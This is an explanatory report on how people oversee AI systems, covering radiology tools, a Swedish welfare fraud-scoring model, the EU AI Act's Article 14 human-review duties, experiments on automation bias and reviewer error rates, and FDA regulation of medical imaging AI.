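# Who Oversees AI Systems, and With Which Tools

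## Who can oversee an AI system, and what oversight consists of

Oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does, judging it against a standard, and intervening when it falls short. Hospitals use AI to flag bleeding on head scans, welfare agencies use it to choose which claims to investigate, and software companies let AI models write and run code. These systems make mistakes, and the people who catch and correct them range from a doctor reviewing one scan to a regulator who has never seen the system run.

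The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight by the same three activities in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026): people supervise a system's operation, assess its outputs and, where necessary, override, suspend or disregard them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add two conditions in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. First, an organisation must deliberately assign oversight to particular people and train them for it. Second, oversight counts as effective only if harm becomes rarer or less severe. The second condition is demanding because an organisation can appoint a reviewer and keep a record of their approvals without preventing any harm.

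Each of the three activities can fail on its own. Monitoring fails if the right information never reaches the overseer, or if the overseer misses it on a cluttered screen or misreads it. Judgment fails through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the overseer's own judgment or other evidence should lead them to reject it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a decision as automated in effect if the person approving it accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Intervention fails when the overseers have no power. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but it could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

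Human overseers also differ in how involved they are in a system's decisions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes, for autonomous AI, between a human in the loop, who influences most or all of the system's decisions, and a human on the loop, who supervises and usually need not act for the system to keep working. Either may aim to take over when the system fails or, which is harder, to catch its errors. According to Gaube and colleagues, the hardest goal is for the person and the system to do better together than either would alone, because the person must then also avoid overriding the system when it is right.

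### The layers of oversight in a head-scan example

Gaube and colleagues separate the work an AI system helps with from the work of overseeing it. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people using it, and the rules and routines around them. The oversight layer contains the overseers, their software and their working conditions, such as how much time they have and whom they report to.

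The worked example is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. In the task layer, the tool highlights suspect regions of each scan, gives a probability of haemorrhage and can move urgent cases up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist reads the images, decides what the report should contain and signs it. The tool can make mistakes when the patient moves, has had earlier surgery or has calcium deposits, or when the scanner is unlike the ones that produced its training data. A missed bleed may delay treatment, and radiologists stop paying attention to the alarms if too many are false.

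The oversight layer then divides into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight, each with its own people and powers.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | The radiologist reporting the scan | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| What they watch | One patient's images beside the tool's flag, heat map and confidence score | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, reporting times and incidents across many patients | Audit findings, adverse event notices, signs of use outside the approved purpose |
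| When | Continuously, case by case | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or software updates | At periodic audits and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Ignore or override the output, seek a second opinion, alert other clinicians | Recalibrate or retrain the tool, narrow its use, suspend it | Order retraining, restrict use, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

Overseers in every layer repeat the same steps: they monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then check what their intervention did. Suppose the tool flags a bleed that is not there. The radiologist compares the flag with the image, sees a risk to the patient, overrides the tool and corrects the draft report. A governance committee would meet too late to help this patient, but it can act on patterns that a single scan doesn't reveal. A clinical safety officer who reviews several weeks of overrides may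 find that they cluster in one group of patients. The committee can then bar the tool from that group, or the clinical lead can suspend it and notify the vendor.

One person may hold several of these roles. The radiologist here is both the tool's user and its real-time overseer. The boundaries between roles are also less clear than the table suggests. In their general definition, Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as happening in real time, but their scan example, in which regulators work from periodic audits and incident notices, is the better guide.

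It is still a design, and hospitals do less in practice. Radiology departments commonly leave AI tools unmonitored after deployment, according to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025). The Stanford group built a second program that runs alongside a commercial bleed detector and rates how much confidence each result deserves, without access to the detector's internals. They tested it on 2,919 head studies. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe closer monitoring as a recent priority at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice since 2019. They found few published accounts of how other hospitals monitor theirs. Elsewhere, hospitals often rely on informal complaints from users, retrospective audits and adverse event reports, which *Federated artificial intelligence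 monitoring service (FAMOS)* classes as manual, reactive and ad hoc. On this evidence, hospitals neglect the systemic layer most.

### The overseers and what they look at

Front-line users such as radiologists see individual outputs in context and can reject them. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, sees many outputs and can change how the system is used or stop using it. The developer, the organisation that built the system, can look inside it and retrain it, but depends on deployers to learn how it behaves in use. Auditors check a system or an organisation against a stated standard and need to be independent of whoever they are checking. Outside evaluators test what a model can do or how it behaves, with as much access as the developer allows. Regulators can demand information and impose penalties under a statute. Courts and journalists usually get involved last, after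 someone has been harmed.

A Swedish case involved most of these overseers. From 2013 the social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to give benefit applicants risk scores, and a high enough score triggered a fraud investigation. In 2018 the ISF, a public body that supervises the agency, concluded from a dataset of cases that the model did not treat applicants for parental benefits equally. The agency rejected the analysis. In 2020 its own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal, but the agency kept using it. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, obtained the ISF's dataset, which covered more than 6,000 people the model had flagged. With the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, it reported that the model wrongly and disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees.

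In IMY's *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), a letter of 19 June 2025, Sweden's privacy regulator cited that article as a reason for opening an inquiry. The regulator told the agency that it had to answer and could face a reprimand, an order or a fine. The agency replied on 5 September, a little over a month after it had stopped using the model. On 18 November, the regulator closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped, according to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). An agency spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* instead attributed the withdrawal to the agency's wish to check the model against the EU's new AI law and to new absence data from employers that would serve much of the same purpose. The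 timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the inquiry influenced the withdrawal.

The ISF had the evidence seven years before the regulator acted, but it could not make the agency accept its conclusion. The journalists could not order anything either, but publishing the finding was enough to bring in a body with legal powers.

Courts can go further than any of these, because a judge can both undo a decision and rule on who is responsible for it. In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, at the direction of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project of the Trump administration. DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. The Miami Herald's *DOGE slammed by judge for AI use in cutting $100 million* reports that one former employee testified that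 he had not defined the term in his prompts and did not know how the chatbot understood it. On 7 May 2026, thirteen months after the cancellations, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled them unconstitutional and found no evidence that staff had meaningfully reviewed the chatbot's reasons. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that government lawyers had argued that any discrimination by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and permanently barred the terminations.

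McMahon examined how an organisation had used a tool, rather than the tool itself. An overseer may look at a single output, at a system's behaviour over time, or at the organisation behind it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for examining the organisation when it trains the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that risk comes from software, computing hardware and governance together, so a test that finds no problems in one model can mislead. A company may test a model well and still leave it open to theft, or cause harm with a model that it uses only internally. Several of these researchers work for groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI developers, and so have some interest in the conclusion. The argument does not depend on that interest, because testing a model's answers cannot reveal who can copy its files.

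### Tools and standards

Overseers of all kinds draw on much the same set of tools:

- Logs record inputs, outputs and human decisions, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.
- Dashboards add up many cases and show trends, such as a rising rate of overrides.
- Explanations, such as a heat map over part of a scan, give a user grounds for accepting or doubting one output.
- Tests measure how a system behaves on chosen cases, before or after release.
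- Audits compare a system or an organisation with a stated standard.
- Incident reports notify an authority or the public that a system caused or nearly caused harm.
- Stop mechanisms let an overseer reject an output, pause the system or withdraw it.

All of these tools have weaknesses. A dashboard that shows averages can hide the errors that matter most to patients. Explanations do not guarantee that the user understands the system. Clinics report few incidents with medical devices, so *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends additional checks on software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, such as having radiologists re-read a random selection. A stop button is of little use to an employee who fears punishment for pressing it, so the EDPS asks for a formal right to halt the whole system without reprisal. The EDPS also suggests testing the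 overseers by inserting artificial anomalies into their work and measuring how accurately and quickly they respond.

These tools don't determine what counts as a failure, so an overseer also needs a standard. Standards come from three sources. The first is law. The Swedish regulator applied data protection law, McMahon applied the US Constitution, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The second is technical standards, which experts agree on through a standards body. ISO/IEC 22989, for instance, sets out degrees of automation, including partial automation, in which some functions run by themselves while an external agent keeps control. The third is a company's own commitments, such as a published safety policy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold developers to their own policies, to regulation and to industry best practice. Using all three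 sources makes sense because companies can set themselves easy standards and laws often lag behind the technology.

The verdict on an AI system can depend on the standard used to judge it. In Sweden, the ISF and the journalists measured how the model treated different groups of people, and the agency replied that the system complied fully with Swedish law. Both could have been right, because they were applying different standards.

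### Auditability and explainability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. A system is auditable if outsiders can evaluate it this way, which depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. It is explainable if a person can understand how it arrives at its outputs. People often confuse auditability and explainability with each other and with transparency, which is how much information about the system is available.

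A system can have one property without the other. Suppose a bleed detector draws a convincing heat map on every scan, but the hospital keeps no record of the tool's flags or the final diagnoses. The radiologist has an explanation, but an auditor has no data for calculating how often the tool is wrong. The Swedish journalists had the opposite problem. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* recounts that the agency refused to give them the model's code or its input variables, so they could not tell which applicant characteristics the model relied on. They could still use the ISF's records to measure which groups it wrongly flagged.

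Even developers struggle to explain how large neural networks work, but an auditor can still measure a model's error rates if someone has kept the records. Those records are often missing. Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which developers regard documentation as slow and optional. They also note a trade-off between internal and external auditors. A company's own audit team can use its findings to improve a product before release, but outsiders rarely see those findings and give them little credit. External auditors have more credibility, but if they start only after release, some of the harm may already have been done.

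### What to ask about any case

Overseers with good tools and a clear standard may still lack the staff, skills, money, access or time to do the job. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, training on known failures, and regular tests of how well operators decide without the system's help. It also says an organisation should not yet use a system that people must constantly correct to keep it from causing harm.

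Gaube and colleagues warn that designers and managers may shift the blame for a failure onto the person who was supposed to catch it, even if that person had no real means of doing so. The EDPS therefore wants every failure to lead to a search for its root cause.

Useful questions about any AI system are who oversees what, with which tools and by which standard. Others are whether those people can stop the system, whether they can tell when they should, and who is accountable if they fail.

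## Human reviewers under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets legal duties on several of these questions. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which are either part of products that EU safety law already regulates (listed in Annex I) or used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, asylum and criminal justice (listed in Annex III). The European Commission expected 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

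For these systems, the Act relies on a person to reduce the risks that remain after testing and data checks. Whether this works depends equally on how many bad outputs reviewers catch and how many good ones they make worse.

### What the developer and the deployer must do

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The developer may build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a hiring tool might show recruiters which parts of a CV lowered a candidate's score, and its developer might instruct the employer to have someone re-read a sample of rejected applications.

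Article 14(4) then lists five things the system must enable its human overseers to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

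A developer can build an override function and a stop button. The other abilities listed in Article 14 depend on what the reviewer knows and notices, so a developer can only make them more likely. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find the choice of automation bias somewhat arbitrary. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, though reviewers are prone to that too.

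Even a willing developer may lack the facts a reviewer needs. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of hiring systems. Many such systems run on another company's general-purpose model. The firm that builds the hiring system must comply with the high-risk rules, but it may not get enough technical information from the model's developer to show that it does. The employer using the system then has even less information.

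Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist of faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is wide because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology.

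Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority" and give them the support they need. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in how the Act handles automation bias, which only the developer's duty mentions. The bias depends partly on the interface, which the developer controls, but also on tiredness, workload, training and whether reviewers have to account for their decisions, and the deployer controls most of these. They argue that courts could plausibly read the same duty into Article 26. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add that the Act lacks provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long human oversight should last.

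*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that a regulator can check whether a company appointed and trained a reviewer, but can't easily check whether the reviewer is able to spot a bad output. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Bauer describes them, adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

### Postponed dates and missing standards

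None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The amendment also addressed member states' slow progress in setting up enforcement.

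The missing documents are harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into technical specifications. If a developer follows one, authorities presume that the system complies with the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

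A company designing a review screen today therefore has the five abilities to aim for but no official method for testing whether its reviewers have them. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that developers will merely tell reviewers that automation bias exists. They read "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, and they want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

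### Whether reviewers catch errors

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, tested human oversight on professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the part of applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers therefore had a record of how every applicant would have performed, which studies of real hiring rarely have.

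The team used these records to train two kinds of AI to predict good workers and reliable borrowers. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version used neither. The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals and had 460 decide alone, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

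The conditions resembled those Article 14(4) requires. The professionals saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, and they could ignore its advice. The researchers also told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference. The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those using the fair AI showed no such preference and those using the generic AI were biased against women. Italian applicants also did worse when the professionals used the generic AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the experiment, found that the shift against women was strongest among male professionals.

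These reviewers often went against the AI. Even when it recommended one applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They would have done better by following its advice. Bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 110 points per loan instead of 120, and recruiters hired people who completed 60 sums instead of 65. Professionals without any AI did about as well as those who had it. These comparisons may overstate the AI's advantage over the professionals, because the team did not test its models on a separate set of applicants.

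Participants rejected much of the AI's advice but still passed on its bias, because even a small bias in the same direction, repeated over thousands of choices, is enough to change which groups get jobs and loans. Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest a further reason: they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

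Other experiments have found people trusting AI too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The report also cites evidence of the same bias in medical diagnosis, and says the strength of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. That variation may explain why the Joint Research Centre found aversion to AI instead of too much trust.

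Accuracy figures can fail to show the effect at all. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared two kinds of decision aid in an experiment with 290 people. One recommended an answer, and the other helped users weigh the evidence for possible answers themselves. Both groups performed equally well, but the people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they decided, so they made a different mix of errors. Experts shifted as much as novices. A company that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy would see no change, even if the new errors affected different people.

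In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, whether the AI was right (17% of ratings) or wrong (21%).

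Some evidence from real decisions comes from courts. In one trial that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, judges followed a risk-scoring tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. The review also cites an analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending where courts used such tools, and one study in which some judges did better than the algorithm. Human reviewers can therefore improve on an algorithm, but an employer or a court can't assume that its own reviewers do.

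### When review makes things worse

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of the 50, a catch rate of 60%, but wrongly overturns 38 of the 950 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of 4%. The reviewer has missed 20 errors and introduced 38, so the total rises from 50 to 58.

If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

errors after review = 50 × (1 − *c*) + 950 × *f*

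Review reduces the number of errors only if 50 × *c* is greater than 950 × *f*, so the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate. In the example, the reviewer's catch rate is only 15 times the false-alarm rate.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 60% | 4% | 30 | 38 | 58 |
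| 80% | 4% | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 29 |

If 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 4% has to catch more than 76% of the errors to reduce the total number of errors. At a catch rate of 60%, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about 3.2%. Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching more errors, because lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point prevents 9.5 errors per 1,000 outputs, while raising the catch rate by one point removes only 0.5. A reviewer who overturns more than 5.3% of the correct outputs adds more errors than they remove, even if they catch every mistake.

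The threshold also depends on the AI's accuracy. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the reviewer in the example would reduce the errors from 200 to 112. If only 10 were wrong, the same reviewer would increase them from 10 to 44. A review step that helped with an early version of a tool can become harmful as the tool improves, even if the reviewer does nothing differently.

In *EduPanel*, planted errors made up about a quarter of the AI's ratings. If every disagreement had reversed the AI's rating, and every reversal of a wrong rating had corrected it, the experts would have reduced the errors from about 245 per 1,000 ratings to 213. Under the same assumptions, if the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and the experts disagreed with right and wrong ratings at the same rates as before, they would have increased the errors from 50 per 1,000 to 123.

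The analysis above treats all errors as equally harmful, which is often untrue. In the original example, review is still worthwhile if missing a wrong output does at least 1.3 times as much harm as overturning a correct one. A bank might reasonably accept a few more refused loans to avoid one fraudulent payout, but it should make that choice knowingly.

Whether a second reviewer helps depends on the rule for combining their judgments. If two reviewers, each with the rates in the example, work independently and the organisation overturns an output only when both reject it, they catch 18 errors and wrongly overturn one or two correct outputs, which leaves about 34 errors. Article 14(5) instead requires both people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, so one rejection is enough to block it. Under that rule, the same two reviewers would stop 42 of 50 false matches and reject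 about 74 of 950 true ones. Total errors rise to about 82, but only 8 false matches get through, which is a sensible trade if a false match can mean a wrongful arrest. Both calculations assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is probably untrue of two people looking at the same AI score on the same screen.

### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, drew a harsher conclusion from the earlier evidence in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world, including the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Green argues that they assume, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms, and that the vast majority of research contradicts this assumption.

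Some of the policies only restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection law does. Green objects that an agency can escape such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Other policies protect the official's discretion to disagree with the machine, but people often disagree at the wrong times. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, while US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in detention. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, with explanations of the output and reviewers who consider all the evidence. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

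Green also argues that a promise of human review makes a bad tool look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, if they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this incoherent because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may only accompany decisions judges would have made anyway.

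Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms. Green's alternative, called institutional oversight, would require a public agency to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and to give evidence that any human review it plans works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could start. Like the EDPS, Green would not let an agency rely on a tool that staff must constantly override.

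Most defenders of human review accept that it often fails but deny that failure is inevitable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. A reviewer may fail because one of these is missing, and an employer can often supply it. For instance, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the power to override but never learned how their choices had turned out, and some brought their own preferences. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) examines how to improve oversight through the user interface and the design of the job itself, which it describes as a neglected part of the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier collect methods from work on bias in courtrooms, including slowing the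 pace, simplifying tasks and keeping records that reveal patterns over many decisions.

Some evidence supports this view. By Green's own account, an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors. In Benk and Miller's experiment, recommendations lowered users' standard of proof, but an aid that left users to weigh the evidence did not, so design makes a measurable difference.

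The Joint Research Centre gave participants in its experiment explanations, an explicit warning and complete freedom to override the AI, but its bias still affected their decisions. This is strong evidence against treating the list in Article 14(4) as sufficient. It is weaker evidence about longer training, feedback or more time, which the experiment did not test. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the centre recommends guidance on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that show decision-makers their own performance and possible biases. An employer could use the same data to work out its reviewers' catch and false-alarm rates.

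There are also reasons to keep a person involved that error rates don't measure. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks why a student keeps failing and learns that the student is looking after siblings at home. The teacher can offer an extension or extra support, whereas a grading system would just record another failure. They also value review because a person, unlike an AI system, can answer for a decision. This defence of human review works only if the reviewer has time to ask such questions, and it is a stronger argument for talking to the student than for having someone click "approve".

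Despite their differences, the two camps make similar practical proposals. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine accepts that oversight sometimes works, but reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations. It argues that the AI Act should make tests of human oversight compulsory. Green would require similar evidence before a government adopts a tool. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it does not prescribe such a test.

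### Who answers when review fails

Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act place duties on developers and deployers, not on individual reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier say a developer could face a substantial fine if its system does not enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but they expect the breach to be hard to prove. One bad decision doesn't show that a reviewer was biased, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Proving bias usually requires evidence from many decisions or an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical form of proof. An expert might check the time stamps on reviews for signs that nobody was paying attention.

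It is often difficult to show that automation bias led a reviewer to the wrong decision, because nobody can say for certain what the right one was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a developer promises that its hiring tool will select every group at a rate at least 80% as high as that of the most successful group. The tool then invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The result is unfair by the developer's measure, but the reviewer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has so far relied more on context than on statistics. The developer, the employer and a court could therefore each defend a different answer.

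Green, like Gaube and colleagues, fears that agencies and vendors will shift the blame onto reviewers. Reviewers may not agree that they are to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash than those with one. Their view fits the usual conditions for moral responsibility, that a person caused the harm and understood the situation well enough. It also suggests a fair way to divide the blame. A reviewer who had the time, information and authority to stop an error should answer for ignoring it. The deployer should answer if the reviewer lacked time, training or authority, and the developer should answer if the system's limits were hidden or it had no workable override.

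A fine does not compensate the person who was harmed, and the AI Act does not set rules on compensation. The main change to compensation comes from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, almost a year before Article 14 starts to apply. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, the directive requires defendants to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. Someone injured by an AI system therefore has a better chance of winning a claim against its developer than before, without having to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

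The directive will help the people in the Joint Research Centre's scenarios much less. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so an applicant who is unfairly refused a job or a loan has to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national rules on fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make AI cases easier to prove in civil courts, but withdrew it in February 2025 and has not proposed a replacement.

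## Doctors and device regulators overseeing AI that reads medical images

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer often learn from a biopsy or a later diagnosis whether a reading was correct, whereas recruiters and loan officers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done. Researchers can therefore measure how well radiologists and AI work together, and a Swedish team has done so with more than 100,000 women.

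In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates image-reading software as a medical device. It decides whether a company may sell the software and collects reports of faults afterwards. Hospitals largely decide for themselves how to use it.

### Routes to the US market

A device's route to market depends mainly on its risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. For a moderate-risk device, the developer usually files a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the developer can file a De Novo request instead. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the developer must supply clinical evidence.

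Almost all AI devices take the 510(k) route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 of the 1,247 on the FDA's list in July 2025, or 96%. A new tool is equivalent if it performs about as well as an older one, even if no one has shown that patients are better off when their radiologist uses it. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) told the FDA that prospective trials of AI devices remain relatively rare and that developers train most imaging models only on past data.

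The list has grown quickly, reaching 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). None used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Patients, providers and manufacturers submitted hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

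### Approving updates in advance

The FDA traditionally judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. But AI developers want to retrain their models, and applying again for every update would be slow. Since 2022, US law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the developer intends to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

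Suppose a company wants to retrain its breast cancer detector on images from a new type of scanner. In its plan, the company might name the scanner, set aside a fixed collection of test images, and require the new version to find at least as many cancers as the old one with no more false alarms. If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. The company would have to apply again to use the same software to predict a woman's future risk of cancer, because that is a different purpose.

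The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application. The FDA also plans to finalise a broader document on managing AI devices over their whole life. One problem for hospitals is that software may have changed under such a plan since they tested it.

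### Why the FDA would not rely on radiologists

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The four types included software that detects and diagnoses suspected cancers. Manufacturers would have judged the risks themselves and drawn up their own plans for monitoring after sale. The company argued that radiologists would readily notice any change in a device that made it less safe or effective.

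The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said the software could contribute to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows the patient's true condition. If software flags a suspicious area on a mammogram, the doctor often can't tell a real cancer from a false alarm without a biopsy. The agency also said that, over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one category of detection software, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of those manufacturers had already won clearance for a similar product.

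That record is a good reason to keep the review, which found problems that experienced companies had missed. The agency also cited the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The refusal may not be final, since FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the agency's device announcements, lists a Federal Register notice of 16 September on exemptions for the same kinds of software.

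### Faults after sale

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too. Manufacturers start most recalls, but the FDA can order one if a device is likely to cause serious harm. A recall can mean correcting the software instead of withdrawing the device.

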